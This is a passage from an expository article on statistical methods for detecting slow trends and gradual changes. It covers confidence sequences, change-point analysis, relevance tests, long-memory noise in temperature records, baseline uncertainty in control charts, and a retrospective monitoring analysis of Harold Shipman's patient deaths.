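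One way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to make each test stricter. Pocock calculates that ten tests at the 1.06% level have a combined false alarm rate of 5%, as do twenty at the 0.75% level. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with the same advice and almost the same threshold, 1.07% for ten tests. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock analyses, the fifth and last comparison was significant at the conventional 5% level, but five tests require 1.58%, so the result was only "interesting but inconclusive". This method works when the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance, which an agency that monitors an institution indefinitely cannot do.

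### Intervals that hold at every look

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the number of looks at the data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The analyst can look after every observation, stop for any reason and still rely on the latest interval.

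Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula. For observations with σ = 1 and tails no heavier than the normal distribution's, the interval after t observations extends a distance w<sub>t</sub> on either side of their average, with

$$w_t = \frac{1.7}{\sqrt{t}}\,\sqrt{0.72\,\log\frac{10.4}{\alpha} + \log(\log 2t)}\,,$$

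where α is the chance that any of the intervals ever misses. With α = 0.05, the interval after 100 observations is ±0.40σ, compared with ±0.20σ for an ordinary one. After 10,000 observations the two are ±0.042σ and ±0.020σ. The formula is simple but slightly wasteful, and Howard and colleagues recommend others for practical use. One of these stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000.

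Some of the extra data that sequential monitoring needs is unavoidable, because the law of the iterated logarithm prevents any confidence sequence from shrinking faster than √(log log t/t). *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) adds that a sequence must be looser early to be tighter later, because all looks at the data share a single allowed error probability. Anyone who knows roughly how long monitoring will last can allocate that probability better. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs confidence sequences that stay close to a fixed-sample bound throughout a chosen range of sample sizes.

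Doubling the width of an interval delays the detection of a step much more than the detection of a trend. A step takes four times as many observations to detect, because the standard error has to halve. A linear trend takes only 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.6, times as many, because the average moves away from the baseline while the interval narrows. If the baseline is known and a trend of 0.01σ per observation begins with the first observation, the ordinary interval should exclude the baseline after about 54 observations and the confidence sequence after about 86.

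### From intervals to an alarm

Like a progressive mean chart, a single confidence sequence detects late changes poorly because its average includes all the earlier stable data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, solve this by starting a new confidence sequence at every observation and keeping the old ones running. While nothing changes, all the sequences estimate the same value, so their intervals should overlap. The detector raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. If the analyst knows the baseline, the detector also compares the intervals with it from the start.

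A false alarm can happen only if at least one sequence misses the true value, and each sequence has at most a probability α of ever missing it. Since only one new sequence starts per observation, Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the ARL<sub>0</sub> is at least 1/α. An analyst who wants an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 sets α to 0.002. The construction generalises one by Lorden, who started a new sequential test at every observation. Page had already interpreted the CUSUM in a similar way.

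For a step of size Δ in independent data that lie between 0 and 1, the average delay is at most of order log(1/αΔ)/Δ², similar to the delay in Lorden's formula. If the baseline is unknown, this guarantee also requires a long stable period before the step. For a step of 0.1 and α = 0.002, the theorem's sufficient condition is a stable period of almost 96,000 observations. The proof uses generous constants, so a shorter period may be enough in practice, but the detector still needs enough data to estimate the baseline before it can detect a departure from it.

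The theorem about delay covers only steps, but the explicit formula of Howard and colleagues gives an idea of the detector's delay for a trend. Suppose the baseline is known, α is 0.002 and a trend of 0.01σ per observation began n observations ago. The latest m observations then average about 0.01(n − m/2)σ. This average first reaches the edge of its interval when n is about 91 and m is about 61, by which time the mean has moved by about 0.9σ. Gan's EWMA chart, also with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500, takes 53 observations, during which the mean moves by about 0.5σ. For a step of 0.5σ, the same calculation gives a delay of about 90 observations, more than twice as many as EWMA or CUSUM charts with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 465 need.

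Some of this extra delay comes from excess caution, since 1/α is only a lower limit on the ARL<sub>0</sub> and false alarms are probably rarer than that limit implies. The rest comes from providing a guarantee that does not depend on knowing the exact distribution, whereas the EWMA's ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 holds only for independent normal data with a known σ.

The detector can also meet a stricter requirement, a cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas give each new sequence a smaller α than the last, so that the total stays below the cap. Later sequences then have wider intervals, and the delay usually grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Such a detector would therefore take longer to detect drift in an institution that had been stable for longer.

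Confidence sequences allow for dependent data, but the sequence of Howard and colleagues tracks the average of each observation's expected value given all the earlier ones. With autocorrelated noise, a high reading raises the expected value of the next, so a persistent excursion shifts this average and may trigger an alarm even though the long-run level has not changed.

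## What does change-point analysis find when a change is gradual?

Change-point analysis, unlike a trend test, looks for the dates when the process behind a record changed. In the usual offline form, the analyst models the finished record as a series of constant levels with jumps between them.

### Splitting a finished record

To look for a single jump in n observations, the analyst tries every possible split and compares the averages on either side. If the first k observations average x̄<sub>1</sub> and the rest average x̄<sub>2</sub>, fitting two means instead of one reduces the sum of squared errors by

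$$R(k) = \frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)^2.$$

The best split is the one with the largest R. Because the analyst picks it from many splits, its R has to be larger to count as evidence of a change than if the split had been chosen in advance. With 500 observations of pure noise, the largest R exceeds 10σ² in about one record in twenty, while the R of a split chosen in advance exceeds 3.8σ² equally often.

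To allow for several jumps, the analyst adds a penalty β for each split to the sum of squared errors and chooses the set of splits that minimizes the total. This works well if the mean jumps. Suppose instead that the mean stays at the baseline for 100 observations, rises by 0.01σ per observation for the next 300, and then stays at 3σ above the baseline for another 100. The table shows the best fit at four penalties. The calculation leaves out noise, which would shift the steps somewhat in a real record.

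| Penalty per split | Position of the splits | Fitted levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100σ² | 250 | 0.45σ, 2.55σ |
| 30σ² | 185, 315 | 0.19σ, 1.5σ, 2.81σ |
| 10σ² | 157, 250, 343 | 0.10σ, 1.03σ, 1.97σ, 2.90σ |
| 5σ² | 142, 214, 286, 358 | 0.06σ, 0.78σ, 1.5σ, 2.22σ, 2.94σ |

The fit approximates the ramp with a series of flat steps, separated by jumps that never took place. The number of steps depends on the penalty. With a single split, the estimated date of change is halfway up the ramp, 150 observations after the trend began. In monthly data, that is an error of more than twelve years, and an analyst who looked for a cause near that date would find either nothing or a coincidence.

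When a change is gradual, more precise measurements make change-point analysis find more changes, so better data do not settle how many there were. On a long trend of slope δ, the penalty and the squared error balance when each step lasts about (6β/δ²)<sup>1/3</sup> observations, with β in units of σ². This has the same form as the cube-root formula for detection delay, so halving the noise shortens the steps by 37%.

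Splitting is much better at detecting a gradual change than at dating it. *Detection of Mean Changes in Partially Observed Functional Data* (Hudecová and Kirch, 2025) compares a test designed for a jump with one designed for a linear trend, using simulated data in which each observation is a whole curve, such as one year's readings. With 50 complete curves and a trend that starts halfway through the record, the jump test detects the change in 81% of simulations and the trend test in 83%. When the trend starts a quarter of the way through, the jump test detects it in 85% and the trend test in 90%. When it starts three quarters of the way through, the jump test does slightly better than the trend test.

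### Bayesian online detection

A Bayesian method can follow such jumps as the data arrive. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published the best-known version, Bayesian online change-point detection, in 2007. It keeps a probability for every possible date of the latest jump. For each date, it estimates the current mean from the data since then and uses that estimate to predict the next observation. When that observation arrives, the method raises the probability of the dates whose predictions fit it well and lowers the others. The analyst specifies how often to expect jumps, which sets the initial probability of a jump at the newest observation. The method signals when the probability of a recent jump passes a threshold.

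As with control limits that follow the data, a slow trend is hard to detect because the estimated mean moves with it, and the old level gradually drops out of the comparison. In *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, Browne (2022) addresses this by using change-points to mark the start or end of a trend instead of a jump in the mean. Between change-points, the process is either stable or drifting at a roughly constant slope, which the model estimates.

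The calculation uses 2,000 "particles", each a guess at the full history of starts, ends and slopes. After each observation, the algorithm copies the particles that predicted it well and discards many of the others. It signals when particles containing a new change-point outnumber those without one by 19 to 1, or by 99 to 1 for a stricter limit on false alarms.

Browne tested the model on 30 simulated streams. The mean was stable for 25 observations, fell by 0.04σ per observation for 100, and then stayed 4σ below the baseline for another 100. The ranges below cover the results at both thresholds.

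| Method | Delay in detecting the start | Shift at alarm | Delay in detecting the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-dynamic model | 22–23 | 0.9σ | 30–36 |
| Bayesian online detection | 53–61 | 2.1–2.4σ | never detected |
| Bayesian step model with known levels | 60–65 | 2.4–2.6σ | never detected |

The two step-based methods each signalled once, near the middle of the ramp, where a retrospective split would also fall. Neither detected the end of the trend, because both had already treated the whole movement as one jump.

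The change-dynamic model's advantage in speed is less impressive than it looks. The third method in the table was given the exact levels before and after the change, which put it at a disadvantage because it was tuned to a jump of 4σ, much like a CUSUM with k = 2. The mean took 50 observations to move even 2σ. By the corrected cube-root formula, a well-tuned control chart with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 would detect this trend in about 23 observations, with at most about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the 25 stable observations. Gan's run lengths under a trend are three decades older than the model, which Browne presents as the first for detecting gradual change online.

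Browne also helped the model by supplying the starting mean, σ, the slope to within 10%, and average durations that matched the simulated ones. With a wider range of slopes, the delays were longer but the other results were almost identical. Unlike a control chart, the model gives a separate alarm when the trend stops and estimates the slope. The slope estimates had a typical error of 0.016σ per observation, or 40% of the true slope.

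Browne also let the mean wander slightly at random, so the trend need not be perfectly straight. When the model allowed random movements of 0.2σ or more per observation, it could barely distinguish a trend from a stable period, because these movements alone could explain either.

The only example with real data is a brain recording of an epileptic seizure. The change-dynamic model signalled the start of the seizure about two seconds earlier than Bayesian online detection, and the end about two seconds later. Nobody had marked the true start and end, and Browne used part of the test data to set the range of slopes, so this recording cannot show which method was more accurate.

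### When did the change begin?

An analyst who expects a trend can fit the finished record with a broken line instead of a staircase. The simplest version is flat up to some date and slopes from then on. As with the GLR chart for trends, the analyst looks for the start and slope that fit best. This works only if the change has that shape.

Vogt and Dette (2014), in *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, estimate when a change starts without assuming its shape. For each date, they test whether the mean was constant up to then. If it was, the running total of the observations should follow a roughly straight line, so the test statistic is the largest gap between the running total and that line. The gap stays small for dates before the change and grows for later ones. The estimated start is, in effect, the date at which the test starts to reject a constant mean.

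The user sets the probability of dating the change too early, which is 10% in Vogt and Dette's examples. There is no similar limit on dating it too late, and the estimates tend to be late. This tendency is stronger for a ramp than for a jump because noise hides the start of the ramp. The error shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For a linear trend, Vogt and Dette's theorem implies that halving the error takes about sixteen times as many observations over the same period. Under the cube-root limit on dating a change of slope, the best possible method would need about eight times as many.

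In simulations, a broken-line fit was more accurate than Vogt and Dette's method when the trend continued to the end of the record. When the mean rose for a tenth of the record and then levelled off, the broken-line fit failed completely, while Vogt and Dette's method still worked. An analyst could add a second bend to the line, but would then have to decide how many bends to allow, the same problem as with the staircase.

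Vogt and Dette apply their method to monthly temperatures in the northern hemisphere from 1850 to 2013 and date the start of the warming trend to 1915. Other reasonable settings give dates between about 1910 and 1920. Since the method tends to date changes late, the trend may have started earlier.

### Has the mean moved far enough to matter?

All these methods assume that the mean was constant for some period. Bastian and Dette (2024), in *Gradual changes in functional time series*, doubt that this is ever exactly true of data such as temperatures, and argue that the means at two dates will always differ "in some decimal place". If so, the result of a test for any change at all depends mainly on how much data the analyst has. A shift of 0.05σ may have no practical importance, but with 10,000 independent observations before it and 10,000 after, it is 3.5 standard errors and highly significant.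 A test with only 50 observations on each side would usually miss a shift of 0.3σ, even if that shift mattered a great deal.

A more useful question is whether the mean has moved by more than some amount Δ, chosen because a departure of that size would matter. Let μ(t) be the underlying mean at time t, without the noise, and μ<sub>0</sub> its average over a benchmark period. The two hypotheses are

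$$H_0:\ \max_t |\mu(t)-\mu_0| \le \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ \max_t |\mu(t)-\mu_0| > \Delta,$$

where t covers the time since the benchmark period. The mean can vary in any way within the band without counting as a change, much as a control chart with an indifference region tolerates small shifts.

Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are Deviations in a Gradually Varying Mean Relevant?*, test whether the mean ever differs from a benchmark average by more than a threshold Δ. They fit a smooth curve to the data, measure its greatest distance from the benchmark, and reject the null hypothesis if that distance exceeds Δ by more than noise would explain. The method requires the mean to change smoothly, and the analyst has to choose how wide a window to average over when fitting the curve.

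Bastian and Dette's multiscale test avoids choosing a window by using many lengths at once. It compares the benchmark average with the average of every later stretch of consecutive observations above a minimum length, which is 20 in their examples. For a stretch of c observations out of n, let D be the distance between the two averages. In units of σ, the test statistic is

$$T = \max_{\text{stretches}}\left[\sqrt{c}\,(D-\Delta) - \sqrt{2\log\frac{en}{c}}\,\right].$$

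The first term measures how far the stretch lies beyond Δ, relative to the noise in its average. The second corrects for the number of stretches, because a record contains many more separate short stretches than long ones, and some will be extreme by chance. Suppose n is 500 and the mean is 0.5σ beyond Δ. The average score is then 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 for a stretch of 20 observations and 7.1 − 2.0 = 5.1 for a stretch of 200. Using both lengths lets the test detect brief, large departures in short stretches and small, lasting ones in long stretches. If the noise is autocorrelated, the test uses a σ that allows for the dependence.

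In theory, the new test detects smaller departures than the earlier one. Its smallest detectable excess over Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. With the usual choice of window, the earlier test's smallest detectable excess falls by a factor of only about 1.7 for the same increase in data. But this result applies to a mean that stays close to or beyond Δ for the whole period after the benchmark.

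A trend that has just crossed Δ has few observations beyond it. With n = 500 and a slope of 0.01σ per observation, the score of the best stretch rises above zero, on average, about 60 observations after the crossing, when the mean is 0.6σ past Δ. This delay again varies roughly as the slope to the power of −2/3.

The simulations are less favourable to the new test than the theory. Bastian and Dette use a mean that oscillates as it rises, and in one case its late peak exceeds Δ by 0.58σ. The table shows how often each test detects this departure when the noise is independent.

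| Observations | Multiscale test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42% | 0% |
| 500 | 74% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 98% |

The new test is far better on short records, the usual problem with slow social or environmental change, but worse on the longest ones. When the peak only just reached Δ, the test gave false alarms in at most 1.5% of simulations with independent noise. With autocorrelated noise the rate rose to 6.7%, slightly above the intended 5%.

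Both papers analyse the average minimum temperature in July at eight Australian weather stations, with the years up to 1950 as the benchmark. The multiscale test finds a departure of more than 1°C at four stations (Boulia, Gayndah, Gunnedah and Melbourne), and of more than 1.5°C at all of these except Boulia.

Boulia is poor evidence that the new test finds changes the earlier one misses, because the earlier test has given very different results there. Bücher and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.6%, strong evidence of a departure of more than 1°C. When Bastian and Dette recalculated the same test, they got a p-value of 73%. Different smoothing windows or versions of the data might explain the discrepancy.

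Bastian and Dette also estimate when the mean first moved by Δ. For Melbourne, the estimates are 1950 for 0.5°C, 1972 for 1°C and 1990 for 1.5°C. A gradual change therefore has a different date for each threshold. The 1950 estimate should not be taken literally, because it is the end of the benchmark period. A stretch qualifies even if it falls short of Δ by a margin for noise, and in a 120-year record the margin for a 20-year stretch is about 1σ. If Δ is smaller than the margin, almost any stretch will qualify.

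### What choosing Δ requires

The user has to set Δ in the units of the indicator. For global temperature, the user can take 1.5°C from the Paris Agreement. Most indicators have no such agreed limit, and σ is a poor substitute because it measures the noise in the readings, not the harm a shift would do.

Bastian and Dette offer a way to postpone choosing the threshold Δ. If the test rejects the hypothesis that the mean has moved by at most 1°C, it also rejects the same hypothesis for any smaller limit. The analyst can therefore raise Δ until the test no longer rejects and report that value as a 95% lower confidence bound on how far the mean has moved. The bound is 1.74°C at Gayndah, 0.87°C in Sydney and 0.17°C in Hobart. Readers can each compare the bound with their own threshold. A threshold meant to trigger action still has to be set in advance, since anyone who sees the bound first can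 set Δ just above or below it to get the answer they want.

How long the mean stays beyond Δ may matter as well as how far it goes, because a brief, large excursion may be harmless where a smaller, lasting one is not. Bücher and colleagues describe a 2019 test by Dette and Wu of whether the mean has spent more than a chosen share of the time beyond Δ. The user then has to choose this share as well as Δ.

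The user also chooses the null hypothesis. These tests assume that the mean has stayed within Δ until the data show otherwise, so a non-significant result may only mean that the record is too short. In the simulations with 200 observations, the earlier test missed the departure every time. Someone who needs assurance that an indicator has stayed within its limits has to start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the departure is larger than Δ, and test whether the data reject it.

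## What happens when the noise wanders or the baseline is uncertain?

The finding that control charts detect slower trends at smaller shifts assumes that the process fluctuates around a fixed, known level until something changes. Many quantities have no fixed level. A city's population carries each year's gains and losses forward, so it wanders even if nothing pushes it in either direction. For such a process the finding can reverse, so that slower trends produce larger shifts before anyone can detect them.

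### When the level itself wanders

The simplest model of a wandering level is a random walk, in which the level moves at each observation by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. After n observations, it is typically about τ√n from its start. A trend of slope δ adds δn to the level over the same period.

The following calculation of the detection delay does not come from a published paper, but it needs only Lorden's formula for a step. The trend changes the mean of the random movements from 0 to δ, which is a step of δ/τ standard deviations. Each observation therefore adds the same amount of information, and

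$$g(n) = \frac{n\delta^2}{2\tau^2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{2\tau^2\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{\delta^2}, \qquad \delta n \approx \frac{2\tau^2\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{\delta}.$$

Halving the slope now doubles the shift at alarm, because the slope is in the denominator. With τ = 0.1σ, a slope of 0.01σ and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500, the delay is about 1,240 observations and the shift is 12σ. The formula for independent noise gives 72 observations and 0.7σ. Over 1,240 observations, the random walk alone typically moves the level by 3.5σ, so even a shift of several σ is weak evidence of a trend. The random-walk formula leaves out measurement noise, which adds only about ten observations to the delay.

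By Siegmund's approximation, a chart with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 would signal after about 170 observations on average, and about a third of the alarms would be due to chance. A fairer comparison raises the ARL<sub>0</sub> until about 10% of the alarms are due to chance. The table makes this comparison, using the corrected cube-root formula for the fixed level and Siegmund's approximation for the random walk.

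| Slope (σ per observation) | Delay, fixed level | Shift at alarm | Delay, random walk with τ = 0.1σ | Shift at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33 | 0.7σ | 120 | 2.4σ |
| 0.01 | 52 | 0.5σ | 470 | 4.7σ |
| 0.005 | 82 | 0.4σ | 1,900 | 9.5σ |
| 0.001 | 240 | 0.2σ | 47,000 | 47σ |

Better measurement hardly helps here, because the delay depends on the ratio of δ to τ, and a more precise instrument changes neither. Taking readings twice as often halves the information in each, so the total stays the same. The analyst can only wait, or find other data that explain part of the wandering and subtract that part.

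Even a little wandering matters if the trend is slow enough. With τ = 0.01σ, the random walk typically moves the level by only 0.1σ in 100 observations, yet by these formulas it sets the limit for any slope below about 0.003σ. The wandering is also hard to notice in advance, because it raises the variance of the difference between successive 100-observation averages by only a third. An analyst would need several thousand observations to detect that increase confidently.

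Ordinary trend tests fail badly on a random walk. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang fitted straight lines to random walks with no trend. The line "explained" about 44% of the variation on average, whatever the record's length, and the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. *Notes on the random walk model*, by Nau, gives the natural estimate of the slope as the last value minus the first, divided by n − 1.

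The standard error of that estimate is τ/√(n − 1), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows than the standard error of a slope in independent noise. When τ = 0.1σ and the slope is 0.01σ, a test at the 5% level needs about 1,090 observations to have a 90% chance of detecting the slope, compared with 109 in independent noise.

### Long memory

Noise can also persist for a long time and still return to a fixed level. In the usual model of autocorrelated noise, the correlation between observations k steps apart is φ<sup>k</sup>, which soon becomes negligible. In noise with long memory, the correlation fades more slowly, roughly as k<sup>2d−1</sup>, where the memory parameter d lies between 0 and 0.5. Many authors use the Hurst exponent, H = d + 0.5, instead. The idea goes back to Harold Hurst's 1951 work on geophysical records. A 663-year record of the Nile's flow has an estimated d of 0.39.

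*The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (Tamazian, Ludescher and Bunde, 2014) describes long-term correlated records as having mountains and valleys. A record that happens to start in a valley and end on a mountain appears to have a trend.

In *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression*, Matalas and Sankarasubramanian (2003) calculated how much persistence inflates the variance of a fitted slope. The table compares two kinds of noise that both have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations.

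| Observations | Variance inflation, short memory | Variance inflation, long memory |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 19.8 |

As the record lengthens, the factor for short-memory noise levels off at (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), the square of the correction in the Weatherhead formula, while the factor for long-memory noise keeps growing. The two factors are almost equal at 25 observations, so the choice of model hardly matters for a short record, but a correction based on the wrong model will fail on a long record even if it works on a short one.

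A common remedy is prewhitening, which subtracts φ times the previous value from each observation before testing for a trend. This removes short-memory correlation completely if φ is known. For the long-memory noise in the table, prewhitening reduces the factor at 1,000 observations only from 19.8 to 6.6. A 5%-level test that treats the prewhitened data as independent would still find a trend in about 44% of records that have none, compared with 66% without prewhitening.

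Long memory also weakens the link between slow trends and small shifts. The standard error of a slope shrinks roughly as n<sup>d−3/2</sup>, so the detection delay is proportional to δ<sup>−1/(1.5−d)</sup>. A random walk follows the same pattern with d = 1. The table shows how the delay changes when the slope becomes ten times smaller.

| Noise | Delay multiplied by | Shift at detection multiplied by |
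|---|---|---|
| Independent or short memory (d = 0) | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Long memory, d = 0.3 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| Boundary case, d = 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Random walk (d = 1) | 100 | 10 |

The reversal therefore begins at d = 0.5, where the noise stops returning to a fixed level. Below 0.5, slower trends are still detectable at smaller shifts, but this advantage shrinks as d rises.

### The dispute over the temperature record

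The choice of noise model can decide whether a trend counts as significant. In *Nature's style*, Cohn and Lins (2005) fitted a straight line to yearly northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002 under several noise models. The slope barely changed, but the p-value, the probability of so strong a trend arising by chance, changed enormously.

| Noise model | Slope (°C per year) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
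| Independent | 0.0045 | 2 × 10<sup>−27</sup> |
| Short memory | 0.0047 | 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| Long memory | 0.0050 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Long and short memory | 0.0045 | 7% |

They also simulated records with no trend. When d was about 0.35, the ordinary regression test gave a false alarm about half the time. A test that allowed for long memory had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5% and lost little power when the noise was independent.

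Cohn and Lins did not dispute that the planet had warmed, but they thought natural dynamics might explain the warming. They suggested that statistical significance may be meaningless for poorly understood systems.

RealClimate's *Naturally trendy?* (2005), a post on a blog by climate scientists, objected that Cohn and Lins's argument was circular. If the warming has an outside cause, it raises the persistence of the record, so a noise model fitted to that record already includes the trend being tested. The post also objected that a planet cannot warm without a source of energy. It recommended estimating the noise from long climate model runs without outside influences. Koutsoyiannis (2005), in *Two comments on “Naturally trendy?” by Rasmus E. Benestad on Real Climate*, defended Cohn and Lins and argued that the fault lay with the standard statistics in climate science.

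Fitting the noise to data that still contain the trend is circular, but it makes a test too conservative, so a trend that passes anyway is convincing. In *Statistical significance of rising and oscillatory trends*, Østvand, Rypdal and Rypdal (2013) fitted long-memory noise to monthly temperatures since 1850 without first removing the warming. The linear trend was clearly significant on land. For the oceans it was barely significant under their most persistent noise model, which does not return to a fixed level. When they removed the linear trend from the land record and fitted the noise again, its estimated standard deviation fell from 0.49°C to 0.39°C.

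The disputed results are also closer than they seem, since Cohn and Lins got p-values below 1% with long memory alone. The trend lost significance only when they combined long and short memory, which makes the noise model more flexible and so better able to produce something that looks like a trend.

Land temperatures vary more from month to month than ocean temperatures, but the land fluctuations persist for less time and the land trend is steeper. A noisy series that soon returns to its level can therefore be better for detecting a slow trend than a smooth one that wanders.

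A badly chosen trend model can make noise appear to have long memory. In *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record*, Poppick, Moyer and Stein (2016) compared a straight line with a trend calculated from greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences on the climate. Warming since 1880 has not followed a straight line, so a linear fit leaves part of it in the residuals, where it looks like slow natural variation. The physically based trend leaves much less. They conclude that one cannot tell from 136 yearly values whether the remaining noise has long memory.

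A sudden change can also make a record seem to have long memory. *Subsampling for General Statistics under Long Range Dependence* (2015) reports a record whose Hurst exponent appears to be 0.96, which would indicate very long memory. When the record is split at an apparent break, the two parts have exponents of 0.52 and 0.50, close to the 0.5 expected of noise without long memory.

Longer records can help, because most of their data come from before the trend. *Long-term persistence in climate and the detection problem* finds long memory in all six northern hemisphere temperature reconstructions it examines. By contrast, in *Bayesian Consistency for Long Memory Processes* (2024), a standard method suggests that monthly global temperatures are strongly persistent, but the paper's own estimate is compatible with no long memory.

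Results for a single region can be even more sensitive to the noise model. Craigmile and Guttorp (2017), in *Modeling and assessing climatic trends*, analysed yearly temperatures in the contiguous United States from 1897 to 2008. As they changed the noise model and allowed for less accurate early measurements, the standard error of the trend rose from 0.12°C to 0.32°C per century. The p-value rose from below 0.01% to 6.6%, even though none of the models included long memory.

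An analyst who cannot identify the right model can at least report a range. Vyushin (2009) compared climate simulations with both kinds of noise and proposed short memory as a lower bound on persistence and long memory as an upper bound, on scales from months to decades. If a trend is significant under both, the choice between them does not matter. If it is significant only under short memory, the record alone does not establish the trend. Evidence about what causes the fluctuations may still establish it, as it did for the climate, but few social indicators can be explained by anything comparable to the laws of physics.

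### How many observations does a baseline need?

Even if the level is fixed, the analyst has to estimate it. The average of 50 independent observations has a standard error of 0.14σ, and an error in this estimate affects a chart in the same way as a shift in the process. The table shows the effect on two CUSUM charts that detect increases, calculated with Siegmund's approximation.

| Error in the baseline | ARL<sub>0</sub>, k = 0.5, h = 4.1 | ARL<sub>0</sub>, k = 0.1, h = 10.7 |
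|---|---|---|
| 0.14σ too low | 150 | 105 |
| None | 370 | 370 |
| 0.14σ too high | 1,020 | 2,500 |

A baseline that is too low causes frequent false alarms, and one that is too high hides real increases. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that CUSUM and EWMA charts suffer most from errors in the mean when they are tuned to small shifts, as suits slow trends. A Shewhart chart is more sensitive to errors in σ. If the analyst underestimates σ by 10%, a typical error when estimating it from 50 observations, the chart's ARL<sub>0</sub> falls from 370 to about 144.

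Does and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 300 individual observations to set up a Shewhart chart, which is 25 years of monthly data. Even with that many, charts perform as intended only on average, and an individual chart may be far off. They therefore recommend widening the limits so that a chart has, for example, a 90% chance of reaching the desired ARL<sub>0</sub>. They think this reduces false alarms with minimal effect on detection.

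An uncertain baseline delays detection more in charts tuned to small shifts. With a baseline of 50 observations and a known σ, Siegmund's approximation gives a required threshold of about 5.7 instead of 4.1 for k = 0.5, and about 35 instead of 10.7 for k = 0.1. Under a trend of 0.01σ per observation, the total takes about 5 more observations to reach the higher threshold for k = 0.5 and about 37 more for k = 0.1. A chart tuned to small shifts can therefore lose its advantage over a less sensitive one if the baseline is short.

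Persistent noise makes the baseline even less certain. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many observations if they are independent, but about 32 times as many if the noise has long memory with d = 0.3. If the noise is a random walk, the series has no fixed level to estimate.

### A trend already under way

So far, the baseline's error has come only from chance. If the trend begins before the learning phase ends, the baseline also absorbs part of the trend. Suppose the analyst estimates the baseline from 100 observations while the mean rises by 0.01σ per observation. Their average is about 0.5σ above the starting level, so half of the rise during the learning phase counts as normal. An alarm meant for a shift of 1σ then comes at a true shift of 1.5σ, 50 observations late. Any rise before the learning phase counts entirely as normal and goes undetected.

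An analyst who suspects this can treat the starting level as unknown, as trend tests do. The likelihood ratio then compares the trend with the constant level that fits best, which runs through the middle of the trend. The information is

$$g(n) = \frac{\delta^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2 n^3}{24},$$

a quarter of the δ²n³/6 available when the starting level is known. Because information grows with the cube of time, the delay rises by a factor of only 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6. For a slope of 0.01σ and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500, it goes from 72 to 114 observations, and the shift at alarm from 0.7σ to 1.1σ.

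A stable period before the trend recovers some of the lost information. With m stable observations followed by n observations of trend, the fraction of the information available with a perfectly known baseline is 1 − 3n/(4(m + n)). If the stable period is as long as the trend, this fraction is 62.5% and the delay is 17% longer than with a known baseline. If the stable period is three times as long, the extra delay falls to 7%. These figures assume that the noise is independent and that the earlier period was stable, which can be checked only approximately from that period's data.

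A baseline that keeps updating with new observations follows a slow trend, as Louw and colleagues' moving control limits do. In a version described by Does and colleagues, the baseline includes new data only after a delay. This helps against a sudden change, but the baseline still follows a lasting trend.

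## How have these methods fared on slow changes in practice?

Run-length tables describe how a chart performs when someone has set it up in advance and watches it, but many slow changes that later proved important had no such chart. Statisticians have therefore gone back to old records to work out when a chart would have raised an alarm, or calculated whether a monitoring programme could detect the change it was meant for.

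### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman was a family doctor (GP) in northern England who murdered patients from the 1970s until his arrest in 1998. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. The killings came in phases and increased after he began to practise alone in 1992.

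Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, re-analysed deaths among his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. They used the sequential test that Wald invented, which adds up the log-likelihood ratio until it reaches an upper boundary, meaning an alarm, or a lower one, meaning no problem. Risk adjustment replaces the fixed baseline with the number of deaths expected among the particular patients a doctor treats. If E deaths are expected and D occur, and deaths are rare and independent, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a doubled death rate is

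$$D\log 2 - E.$$

Each actual death adds 0.69 to the score and each expected death subtracts 1. With 10 deaths expected, 20 actual deaths give a score of 3.9, so the data are 48 times as probable if the rate has doubled as if it has not changed. Ten actual deaths give a score of −3.1.

With boundaries that Spiegelhalter and Grigg's group considered reasonable, the test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared Shipman with. The choice of baseline therefore moved the alarm by far more than a choice between a CUSUM and an EWMA chart could. Even the 1985 alarm would have come late, since the woman Shipman killed just after it, in January 1986, was his 65th known or probable victim.

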